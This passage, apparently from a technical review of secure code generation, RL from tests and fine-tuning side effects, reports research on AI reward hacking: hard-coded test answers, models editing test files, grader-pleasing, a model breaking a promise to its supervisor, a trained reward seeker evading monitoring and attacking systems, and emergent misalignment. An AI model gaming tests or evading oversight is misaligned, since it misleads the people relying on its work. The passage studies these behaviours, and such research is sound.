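2. Software checks each weakness against the CWE catalogue and looks up its official description and the recommended precautions.
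3. The software adds these to the prompt, and the second model writes the program. Its weights don't change, and it sees no example programs.

The researchers compared BRACE with other methods on CyberNative, using four open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion weights and 142 test tasks in each of three languages. One of those methods, *RESCUE* (2025), puts retrieved secure code and written guidelines in the prompt. SVEN and LoRA used other CyberNative tasks for training, while SafeCoder used its own data. The table shows the average share of safe programs across the four models.

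| Method | C++ | Java | Python | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General request for secure code | 31.7% | 47.4% | 22.5% | 33.9% |
| Warnings about random weaknesses | 32.9% | 60.4% | 39.3% | 44.2% |
| SafeCoder | 37.7% | 49.4% | 42.3% | 43.1% |
| RESCUE | 59.9% | 52.6% | 44.5% | 52.3% |
| SVEN | 60.9% | 63.4% | 67.8% | 64.0% |
| LoRA on secure programs | 90.0% | 43.5% | 70.0% | 67.8% |
| BRACE | 86.6% | 93.1% | 93.8% | 91.2% |

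The random warnings came from the same catalogue and had the same format, so most of BRACE's advantage must come from naming relevant risks. The models also seem able to take the right precautions without advice on how to avoid a weakness. When the prompt gave only the numbers and names of three weaknesses, they wrote safe code 88.0% of the time. RESCUE clearly beat the general request in C++ and Python, but its guidelines may have helped as much as its examples. In Java it had no examples to retrieve.

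LoRA's results differed greatly between languages, which its average doesn't show. LoRA was slightly better than BRACE in C++ but worse than the general request in Java. Fine-tuning can evidently do very well on this benchmark, and it might have done so more consistently if the researchers had chosen settings for each language instead of taking them from earlier work or common practice.

### Can the 91.2% be trusted?

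The judge that produced these figures was not independent of the benchmark, because it is a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, that the researchers fine-tuned on CyberNative's own secure and insecure programs. It correctly classified 95.5% of the programs in that dataset but only 83.8% of a hand-labelled sample of model-generated Python programs. It also wrongly rejected at least a tenth of the safe programs in that sample. At that rate it could accept at most about 90% of any set of programs, yet it accepted 93.8% of BRACE's Python programs. Its error rate must therefore vary between methods, which makes the exact percentages unreliable. The bias needn't favour BRACE, since SVEN and LoRA were trained on programs from the same dataset as the judge.

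CyberNative doesn't test whether the programs complete the task, either. One task is to copy the text "This is a long string" into a space that is too small for it. BRACE's safe version shortened the text.

Other benchmarks suggest that BRACE mostly preserved correctness. On HumanEval, the four models solved 79.9% of the problems with it and 79.7% without it, although the smallest model lost 4.9 points. On CWEval, the share of tasks with a working program fell from 81.1% to 78.9%, but the share with a program that was both working and secure rose from 49.7% to 69.6%, compared with 64.7% for RESCUE. BRACE's advantage over the general request was about 8 points in CWEval's tests and 57 points in the judge's assessments. These two evaluations used different tasks and models, and CWEval allowed ten attempts, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the 8-point figure is better evidence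 because it comes from real tests. Xu and colleagues didn't test any fine-tuned models on CWEval, so only the judge's assessments support BRACE's lead over LoRA.

On BaxBench, where the programs are complete back ends, Gemma 4 31B wrote a secure, working program for 33.8% of the tasks by default, 37.3% with the general request and 42.2% with BRACE. The share of programs that worked, whether or not they were secure, fell from 65.9% to 62.0%.

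### Where the warnings come from

The selector in BRACE was also Gemma 4 31B, which is much larger than the models in the CyberNative comparison. Those models may have been able to avoid a weakness, but a stronger model selected which one they should look for. Yan and colleagues had each model write its own warnings. On the SecCodePLT benchmark, the weakness each task was designed to provoke appeared in 15.0% of GPT-4o's programs without warnings and 2.6% with them. The warnings made much less difference for most smaller models. On another benchmark, SecurityEval, GPT-3.5-turbo got worse with warnings, going from 12.4% to 22.3%.

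The quality of the warnings explains some of this. On SecurityEval, the rate fell by an average of 10.8 points when a model's warnings included the right weakness and rose by 3.4 points when they didn't. But these figures come from CodeQL, and there was no check on whether the programs still worked.

A model may also recognise a flaw in its finished code that it failed to anticipate. Blain and Noiseux showed models 89 vulnerable programs that the models had written, and the models found the problem in 70. This could overstate their ability, because a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 89 out of 89.

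### Evidence in favour of fine-tuning

In *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on secure examples removed more weaknesses than any of three prompting strategies, one of which included insecure examples to avoid. This ranking differs from the BRACE study's. They tested five models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, on ten scenarios in four languages. Every method could eliminate SQL injection, where an attacker slips commands into a database query, but missing input checks were harder to fix. Some repairs also introduced new weaknesses, often in the code added to check the input.

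This study used CodeQL to judge the programs, and its ten scenarios can cover only a small part of what a team writes. Its result does fit LoRA's success in C++, since training on secure examples should work best against a narrow set of recurring weaknesses. But the two studies tested different prompts, and neither shows that training or prompting produces more secure code in general.

Both approaches should also be compared with a simpler one: generating several programs and letting software choose among them. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) tested 66 methods for improving code quality, including security, on Gemma 4 31B. Only one method clearly beat this simpler approach on its main goal, which is about what chance would produce. The security methods reduced warnings from analysers far more often than they increased the share of programs that were both secure and working. Kadam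 also found that leading coding agents, which use much stronger models, wrote working but insecure code for about four in ten tasks on SusVibes, a benchmark of larger projects built from real repositories.

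## What changes when fine-tuning rewards passing tests?

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from tests rewards any program that passes, whether or not it matches a reference solution. In recent studies, it has raised the scores of models that had already been through supervised fine-tuning by roughly 1 to 10 percentage points. It works poorly on tasks where the model almost never succeeds, and it rewards programs that pass the tests without doing what the user asked.

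Each request in the training data is paired with tests instead of a program. The answer `dict(zip(keys, values))`, which failed Conala's exact-match comparison, would earn the full reward. Tests that call `date_parse` enforce that name, but comments, layout and helper functions don't affect the reward. A team that wants its conventions followed still has to supply them through the prompt, supervised training or a reward that checks them.

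### From test results to new weights

Many recent projects use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several programs for the same request, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. Software runs the tests and gives each program a reward, usually 1 if it passes all of them and 0 otherwise.
3. The software compares each reward with the group's average.
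4. It changes the weights to make the tokens of above-average programs more probable and those of below-average programs less probable.

The comparison in the third step produces a number called the advantage. For program i in a group with rewards r, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give it as

```
A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)
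```

Suppose that two of eight programs pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each passing program has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each failing one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. (Some software divides by seven instead of eight when it computes the standard deviation, which gives +1.62 and −0.54.) Leaving out some safeguards, the update then increases

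```
Σ_i A_i Σ_t log p_θ(y_i,t | x, y_i,<t)
```

The inner sum is the supervised objective, with the model's own program y_i in place of a human-written target. A passing program therefore works like a training example with a weight of 1.73, and a failing one like an example to avoid. Clipping, one of the safeguards, limits how far a single batch can move a token's probability. With the common limit of 20%, if a token in a passing program starts at a probability of 0.50, the update stops raising it at 0.60.

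If all eight programs fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the request. A model that solves a task 2% of the time will fail all eight attempts 85% of the time, so it learns mostly from tasks of medium difficulty.

The reward also doesn't indicate which line is wrong. When one wrong line makes a program fail, every token gets the same negative advantage, including those in the correct lines. Training favors the correct lines only over many samples, because they also appear in programs that pass.

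*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) found that partial credit, such as 0.9 for a program that passes nine of ten tests, did not consistently improve on all-or-nothing rewards. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026), rewards based on running the programs raised Qwen2.5-Coder's HumanEval score from 88.4% to 91.5%, about five more problems, while rewards for similarity to a reference solution often improved one benchmark and harmed another.

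### The same model under both kinds of training

Two studies from autumn 2026 tried supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning separately and together on the same starting model. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) trained NVIDIA's 30-billion-weight Nemotron-3-Nano for programming contests in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*. The supervised stage used 1.2 million worked solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They tested on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, which gives partial credit, so the score is a share of the available points.

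Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, trained a 30B model to repair bugs in real repositories. They used 5,061 recorded repairs by Qwen3-Coder-30B as supervised examples, weighted towards the better ones, and tested the model on 270 issues from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark that were held out of training.

| Study and measure | Untrained | Reinforcement only | Supervised only | Supervised, then reinforcement |
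|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ficek and colleagues, contest score | 21.7% | 24.9% | 46.7% | 48.5% |
| Mohsin and colleagues, pass@1 | 31.9% | 35.9% | 35.2% | 43.0% |
| Mohsin and colleagues, pass@8 | 46.7% | – | 51.1% | 60.7% |

Supervised training helped far more than reinforcement learning in the contest study, probably because its examples came from a model that scored 55.3% on the same contest. Imitation can pass on techniques that the smaller model would rarely produce without it. The bug-repair examples contained no such outside knowledge, and there the two methods, each used alone, solved about as many issues (95 and 97). The contest comparison is also uneven in scale, since reinforcement learning alone ran for 30 steps of 1,024 programs (about 31,000 in total), while the supervised stage went through its 1.2 million solutions three times.

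In the bug-repair study, reinforcement learning added 21 solved issues after supervised training but only 11 without it. A model that starts with a higher success rate produces more groups of attempts with both passes and failures, which would explain the difference. The gain may not come only from rewarding correct repairs, because the reward also scored the tests the model wrote to check its own work. With the full reward, those tests rejected 87.4% of incorrect repairs, up from 73.0% after supervised training. When Mohsin and colleagues rewarded only correctness, that improvement was about a third as large.

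Other projects have also benefited from reinforcement learning after supervised training. In *X-Coder* (2026), it raised a 7B model's score on the contest benchmark LiveCodeBench from 60.3% to 62.9%. In *DRIVE* (2025), it raised a 32B model's scores on several versions of that benchmark by 8 to 10 points. Training conditions also have to match those in use. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair* (2025), reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 17% to 24% in the simplified setup where the model had trained, but hardly at all in the full one.

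Reinforcement learning may improve on further imitation because it trains the model on its own failures. A demonstration in a prompt or training set normally shows only a finished solution, not the mistakes this particular model tends to make. Reinforcement learning samples those mistakes and makes them less likely. *ExecCritic* (2026) offers some support from a related task, writing a test that fails on buggy code and passes on the repaired version. Qwen3.5-35B succeeded 22.2% of the time at first, 39.6% after supervised training and 62.2% after reinforcement learning. Doubling the supervised examples from 5,000 to 10,000 had brought diminishing returns.

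### New ability or better odds?

Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it solve familiar ones more often. A high pass@1 doesn't show which is right. Suppose a model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%. But with 100 attempts per problem, the original model almost always solves A and solves B 87% of the time, for an average of 93%, while the trained model can't exceed 50% because it never solves B.

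Yue and colleagues found this pattern in code, mathematics and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. In one published sample of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 with repeated attempts before reinforcement learning and 20 afterwards, including only one it had not solved before. In mathematics, 450 training steps raised pass@1 on held-out problems from 10.2% to 28.3% but lowered pass@256 from 69.1% to 63.9%. Most of that loss came after step 150. Training a model to imitate a stronger one, by contrast, raised the mathematics scores at every number of attempts.

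The clearest evidence on the other side comes from a programming puzzle. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, invented a small language for an old game about sorting robots by their coloured tape. Even with the language's rules in its prompt, Qwen3-4B solved none of the puzzles in one family in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary GRPO made no progress, as the zero advantages would predict. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test passed, and after this warm-up they switched back to all-or-nothing rewards. For about 450 steps the model still solved under 1% of the puzzles. Its score then rose abruptly, and it eventually solved all of them.

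The term "better odds" hardly fits that result, since a program that never turns up in thousands of attempts is of no use to anyone. But the method failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the score stayed at zero throughout. The two results are compatible, because an all-or-nothing reward can only strengthen something the model already writes occasionally, whereas partial credit can lead it towards programs it has never written. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that in mathematics, some previously unsolved problems became solvable while the model lost the ability to solve others.

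Most developers want the first program to work, so they benefit when the odds of that improve. The losses matter more to someone who can generate hundreds of programs and has good tests for choosing among them. Eight attempts seem too few to reveal the losses, since pass@8 rose by almost ten points in the bug-repair study.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

Suppose a developer asks for a function that reads Roman numerals, and the model can see the three tests that determine its reward:

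```python
def roman_parse(text):
    return {"IV": 4, "IX": 9, "XII": 12}[text]

assert roman_parse("IV") == 4
assert roman_parse("IX") == 9
assert roman_parse("XII") == 12
```

The function contains only the expected answers, so it crashes on "VII" but still earns a reward of 1. Researchers call this reward hacking. If the model tries to solve the task properly in its other seven attempts and fails each time, the function's advantage is +2.65, compared with +1.73 for each pass when two of eight attempts pass. GRPO therefore reinforces hard-coded answers most strongly on tasks the model can't yet solve properly. Google's 2021 model wrote a similar function for Woodall numbers without any such training, but reinforcement learning can make this occasional behavior routine.

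ImpossibleBench measures how often models game tests by changing the tests to contradict the task, so that a model can pass only by gaming them. According to *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on an Anthropic safety report from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview gamed 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems, and 20.0% when the prompt told it not to. The older Claude Opus 4.6 gamed 45.0% without that instruction and 37.5% with it. These rates don't carry over to ordinary work, where a model usually has an honest way to pass.

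Supervised training can also teach models to cheat on tests. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) had models solve arithmetic puzzles in a setting where they could also tamper with the tests. When just 1% of the supervised examples contained cheating, the models learned to cheat, and later reinforcement learning made the cheating more common and spread it to other kinds of task. A team that trains a model on another model's programs should therefore check those programs against tests that the other model had no access to.

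### What stronger and hidden tests change

A single hidden test, such as "VII", would reduce the reward for the Roman-numeral function to zero. Stronger tests also catch unintentional mistakes. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) collected 1,964 attempts at 41 recent contest problems, of which 596 passed all the public sample tests. New tests written by a coding agent exposed 95.2% of the faulty programs among those 596, compared with 80.9% for the best existing method. These percentages count only faults that the compared test suites could reveal. Larger programs probably need hidden tests most. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites a benchmark, SpecBench, on which the gap between visible and hidden test scores grows with the amount of code.

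Hidden tests don't stop a model from interfering with the grading. An agent that can run commands might edit the test files or find the accepted solution in the repository's history. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes several precautions against this. The developers removed later changes from the repositories and tested each submission in a separate environment, which the agent's changes to its own environment couldn't affect. A second model checked passing submissions for gaming, and any it caught received no reward. The report's description doesn't include how much gaming remained, and any such check will miss some.

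### Pleasing the grader

A model might learn one trick, such as hard-coding answers, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. The two are hard to tell apart when the grader rewards what the user wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what models believed. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers list comprehensions and users prefer `for` loops, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy then writes code in the style its documents say the grader prefers, the model is following the grader over the user.

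The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the later stages followed the grader's preferences more often on three matters of style: comprehensions, quotation marks and error handling. Their choices changed much less when the conflict was between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so it is unlikely that the later stages had simply become better at remembering the documents.

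The effect extended to honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and then couldn't finish the task without it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Training stage | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model could look more or less honest than the early one, depending on what it believed about the grader. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-OSS-120B that had learned to pass coding tasks by editing the test files. Swapping the grader's supposed preference changed this version's use of comprehensions by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. So a model trained this way may also adapt its code style to an imagined grader's preferences, which a team would notice only when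 those preferences differ from its own. However, the o3 trend comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and it was weaker in two of the four main evaluations.

### Effects beyond coding

Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues as evidence that rewarding a model for gaming its tasks can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. In Anthropic's later *training a misaligned reward seeker*, researchers trained a large model on 80 environments they knew to be exploitable. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. Its behaviour seemed directed at scoring highly on the task at hand, even by harmful means.

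Both the test-editing model and this one learned in settings that reliably rewarded cheating. It is less clear how much of this effect remains when developers catch most of the cheating. Changing what the model believes about cheating doesn't seem to be enough to prevent the wider misbehaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) first trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, but the wider misbehaviour still occurred. Supervised fine-tuning on insecure code can also produce such effects without rewards.

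## What else changes when a model is fine-tuned on code?

Fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses for every request, so it can affect tasks well beyond the new one. Public models with extra training on code have lost much of their ability to follow instructions, although the model in one small LoRA project lost very little. Training on insecure code has also made some models give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Later training on harmless data removes most of this behaviour, but ordinary tests can miss what remains.

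### Why training on one task damages others

The fine-tuning loss measures only how probable the model makes the target programs in the training set, so it can fall even as the model gets worse at other tasks, such as answering questions about a text. Researchers call this decline catastrophic forgetting, although the model may retain an ability that it no longer shows.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, separated these two cases with small models that had learned an artificial grammar. They deleted half of the grammar's rules and continued training on sequences that used only the rest. The models soon stopped writing anything that used the deleted rules. But they could still interpret those rules in their input and predict what came next for orders of magnitude more steps. That ability faded as random variation between training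 batches slowly moved the weights.

A model that had learned English and French behaved similarly when its training continued on English alone. It stopped writing French long before step 100, but recovered it immediately if French was added back to the training data within about 100 steps. After that, French was much harder to relearn.

The learning rate η, which sets the size of each update, affected the two stages differently. The number of steps before the output changed was proportional to 1/η, and the number before the deeper damage was proportional to 1/η². At a third of the learning rate, the new behaviour takes three times as many steps to appear, but the damage takes nine times as many. This is an argument for a low learning rate and early stopping, but it rests mostly on small models. When Luo and colleagues trained two small Qwen2.5-Coder models on particular formatting habits,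 they saw the same separation only in some cases.

### How much ability models lose

*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compares each of eight popular public models that had extra training on code with the model it came from. The table shows average scores in percent.

| Ability | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Solving contest problems (LiveCodeBench) | 20.1 | 55.5 |
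| Following instructions (IFEval) | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| Writing exactly three comment lines in a contest solution | 31.5 | 19.1 |
| Answering questions about a text (SQuAD2.0) | 86.1 | 62.5 |
| Answering questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 95.9 | 62.2 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 77.0 | 65.9 |

The result for comment lines matters most to a team with its own conventions. Fine-tuning can teach a model the habits in its training code while making it worse at following a rule in the prompt.

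In some of these cases, the model probably still has the knowledge but answers in the wrong form. Tang and colleagues also trained models to estimate nutrients from descriptions of meals, and one of them answered "Hello, world!" with an amount of carbohydrate. To correct this, they show the fine-tuned model's answer to the original model, which then writes the final one. For the coding models, this method scored 53.4% on LiveCodeBench and 74.8% on IFEval, keeping nearly all of the gain in coding with almost no loss in instruction following. It requires running two models for every request.

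FORM-8B, the particle-physics model, lost far less. It solved one fewer HumanEval problem than before fine-tuning. Chargeishvili attributes the small loss to QLoRA, which trained only 0.5% of the parameters. But none of his three general benchmarks focuses on following instructions, where the models in the table lost 30 points.

Training can also weaken one coding skill while improving another. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) followed a base code model through instruction tuning and found that it tended to get worse at filling gaps in existing code, a skill that editor autocomplete needs. After training on the first 5% of about 75,000 examples, the model scored as high on writing whole functions as it did at many later checkpoints. A team may therefore lose little by stopping much earlier than planned.

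### Does LoRA prevent the losses?

LoRA freezes the model's original weights, which should help preserve what the model could already do. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) found that LoRA did forget less than full fine-tuning when trained on code and mathematics, but it also learned less from the same data. The difference in learning was clearest when pre-training continued on billions of tokens. When the training data was pairs of requests and answers, a higher LoRA rank removed most of the difference.

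*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in BERT, an older language model, trained on several text tasks in turn. Average forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA. But the fully fine-tuned model had higher average accuracy at the end, 64.5% compared with 59.5%, so LoRA may have forgotten less partly because it had learned less.

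LoRA doesn't always cause less forgetting than full fine-tuning. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025), the two methods caused about equal forgetting, possibly because the models could already translate well and needed only small changes. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026), LoRA with a rank of 8 did substantially more harm than full fine-tuning on two contest-programming benchmarks, after nine passes through the data. LoRA is a sensible default, but models fine-tuned with it still need to be tested for lost abilities.

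### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered a strange side effect of fine-tuning, which they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned several models, including GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, to answer programming requests with insecure code. The users in the dataset hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't mention the flaws.

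The researchers then asked the models open questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make money quickly or what they would wish for. The fine-tuned models sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or lied about facts, though the training data contained none of this. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned in this sense, rising to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

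Two control datasets help narrow down the cause. The first contained secure programs for the same requests. The second contained the same insecure programs, but the users asked for them for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. An invented pair shows the difference:

```python
# Request in the insecure dataset:
# Write a function that welcomes a user by name.

# Request in the teaching dataset:
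# I teach a security course. Write a vulnerable
# function that welcomes a user by name.

# Target program in both:
def welcome(name):
    return f"<p>Welcome {name}</p>"
```

Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original tests. Ordinary training on code therefore isn't enough to cause it, and the effect of training on insecure code depends on what the user requested. Betley and colleagues suggested that secretly giving a user insecure code is how a malicious assistant would behave, while giving a teacher a requested example is not. Training on secretly insecure answers may make the model act more like a malicious assistant in general.

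Emergent misalignment may not require malicious training data, however. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced some emergent misalignment by training GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on popular tastes had no such effect.

### Misalignment that ordinary tests miss

One possible remedy is to continue training on good answers. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful, harmless chat answers. After all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When a system prompt told it to format each answer as a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code data, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the prompt. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The later training removed most of the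 problem, but what remained would be easy to miss with the standard questions alone.

Mixing good and bad data in one training set worked much less well. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code and only 10% were harmless chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. Under the Python-string prompt, the picture was very different:

| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o, Python-string prompt | GPT-4.1, Python-string prompt |
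|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Cutting the share of insecure code in the training data from 90% to 20% barely helped GPT-4o, probably because insecure code and harmless chat data look so different that a model can learn a separate habit for each. When the harmless data comes after the insecure code, no new insecure examples reinforce the coding habit.

A topic, as well as a format, can trigger misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were normal. None of the model's answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when it was a fishing trip. By analogy, flaws confined to a company's payment code might affect the model mainly when a conversation turns to payments.

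These results also weaken the conclusion from the teaching control, because a legitimate reason in the request considerably reduces misalignment but can also become a cue that triggers it. GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching dataset looked normal on the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned preparing material for a class. The corresponding rate for GPT-4o was 0.3%. Training on secure code had almost no effect with the same prompt.

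### Is the bad behaviour new?

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) argues that training on insecure code weakens a model's earlier safety training and lets behaviour from before that training return. The paper compares three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the instruction-tuned model, and the instruction-tuned model after further training on insecure code. The base model and the insecure-code model assigned similarly high probabilities to a harmful answer that began with a wish to kill dangerous humans, while the instruction-tuned model assigned it a much lower one. After the words "I wish I could", the instruction-tuned model favoured "help" and "provide", but the other two gave more weight to words like "control" and "erase".

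Giordani also compared the updates that the insecure and teaching datasets would cause. The two datasets had identical target programs, but their updates often pointed in unrelated or opposing directions, which fits the finding that the request matters. However, he subtracted a mean from the updates before comparing them. If it was the mean over both datasets, the subtraction alone would make the two groups look more opposed than they are.

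Giordani doesn't claim that this analysis proves the cause. Erosion alone also doesn't easily explain why the misalignment depends so heavily on the prompt, since a model that had lost its safety training should misbehave in ordinary conversation too. The results of Luo and colleagues suggest a compromise. If fine-tuning changes what a model writes long before it erases what the model can represent, training on insecure code could suppress good behaviour without destroying it, and later training on harmless data could suppress the bad behaviour just as incompletely. Nobody has tested this directly on emergent misalignment.

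### Bad examples in the prompt

Afonin and colleagues reported in 2025 that narrow bad examples in a prompt can also produce broad misalignment, without any change to the model's weights. They explain this as a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that telling a model to prioritize the context strengthens the effect.

In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, presented either as demonstrations or as documents. The share of misaligned answers was below 1% with documents and 30 to 32 percentage points higher with demonstrations. The effect persisted on 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, medicine or crime, where 28.6% of answers were misaligned after the finance demonstrations.

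The rate depended on whether the prompt invited the model to continue the pattern. When the researchers told Gemini to follow the style and attitude of the financial documents, the rate rose from 0% to 68%. The same instruction had no harmful effect with safe documents. The researchers also tried two attacks that used such instructions, each with financial and sports advice. A system message that marked the text as untrusted evidence brought the rate back to zero for both.

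This effect needs far fewer examples than fine-tuning, where researchers have typically used thousands, but it depends more on the model. Grok 4.1 also gave more misaligned answers after demonstrations, while GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 did not. Some older open models did not show the effect even with 128 examples. In Gemini, the finance effect was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened with more, because the model refused more often.

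The effect of fine-tuning also lasts longer than that of examples in a prompt. Removing the examples ends their influence on later requests, whereas the fine-tuned GPT-4o still showed traces of the effect after 10,000 good examples. A team that discovers bad training data may therefore have to go back to the original model.

Liu and colleagues used advice rather than programs, so their rates don't show how insecure code in a prompt would affect a model. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, vulnerable demonstrations barely changed the security of new code, but the experiment didn't measure broader behaviour. If an agent isn't meant to imitate the old code it retrieves, it still seems wise to label that code as reference material.

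### Changing what a model learns from bad data

The teaching dataset suggests a way to use flawed training data with less harm. In inoculation prompting, a developer adds to the training requests an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, then leaves it out when people use the model. Tan and colleagues demonstrated this with mathematics answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. After training with "You always speak in Spanish" in the system prompt, GPT-4.1 answered new questions in English but still often in capitals.

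Using the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during fine-tuning on insecure code almost eliminated emergent misalignment on the standard questions, although the model still wrote insecure code. A similarly worded instruction that didn't mention any flaw did not have this effect, so the instruction's meaning must matter.

Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the bad answers less surprising, which the loss formula helps explain. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model gives the unescaped `name` in the greeting function a probability of 0.3 after the plain request and 0.9 after the request for a vulnerable example. That token contributes 1.20 to the loss in the first case and 0.11 in the second. The second pair therefore pushes the weights much less towards writing the flaw, and does so in a context that asks for one.

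In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the method while training the base model Qwen2-7B only on programs that hard-code the expected test results. When the training prompts included an instruction to pass the given test and fail on other inputs, the resulting model cheated less and solved more problems correctly than a model trained without the instruction. Two of the four instructions they tried produced models that solved more problems than the original base model. These models had presumably learned Python syntax and the expected form of an answer without learning to cheat by default.

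Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing an instruction by trying several on the model before fine-tuning and picking the one that best produces the unwanted behaviour. This predicted success fairly well in four cases, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90, but failed for the Qwen2 base model, which didn't follow any of the instructions. In early experiments, the protection also seemed to weaken with longer training.

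An inoculated model can still show the unwanted behaviour, sometimes in response to innocent prompts. Dubiński and colleagues found that an inoculated GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers when the system prompt was "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which had no such effect on the original model. In a related experiment, DeepSeek-V3.1 was trained on deliberately false trivia answers. Including the reasoning behind each answer in the training data reduced the share of misaligned answers from 6.3% to 3.1% when the model was given the original instruction again.

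Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, reduced such leaks by leaving some good examples without the instruction. Their experiments didn't involve code. In the training data, 5% of the examples were free of the unwanted behaviour. The researchers repeated these examples until they made up a quarter of the training set, and paired them with varied ordinary prompts. Mistaking bad examples for good ones undid much of the benefit, but mistaking good ones for bad did little harm. A team that can't tell whether a program is secure should therefore treat it as insecure.

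Users could still type the instruction themselves. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) replaced the instruction with a new token that the developer trains beforehand and removes before release. The table shows how often three models hard-coded answers to new Python problems.

| Model | No inoculation, ordinary prompt | English instruction, ordinary prompt | English instruction, asked to hard-code | New token, ordinary prompt | New token, asked to hard-code |
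|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 96.3% | 4.9% | 75.6% | 4.4% | 29.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98.5% | 5.3% | 80.1% | 5.4% | 73.7% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 87.1% | 5.7% | 80.9% | 5.6% | 10.4% |

Both versions greatly reduced hard-coding under ordinary prompts. Both also included correct solutions in the training data, as Dymkiewicz and colleagues recommend, so the reduction can't be attributed entirely to the instruction or token. The new token helped least with Gemma, but untrained Gemma already hard-coded 96.9% of its answers when asked to. The method did not reduce sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong.

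Anthropic has already used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to Africa and Holmes. For a team with a few thousand programs of its own, removing the bad ones is probably simpler. Inoculation makes more sense when most of the useful examples also contain the flaw.

### What to test after fine-tuning

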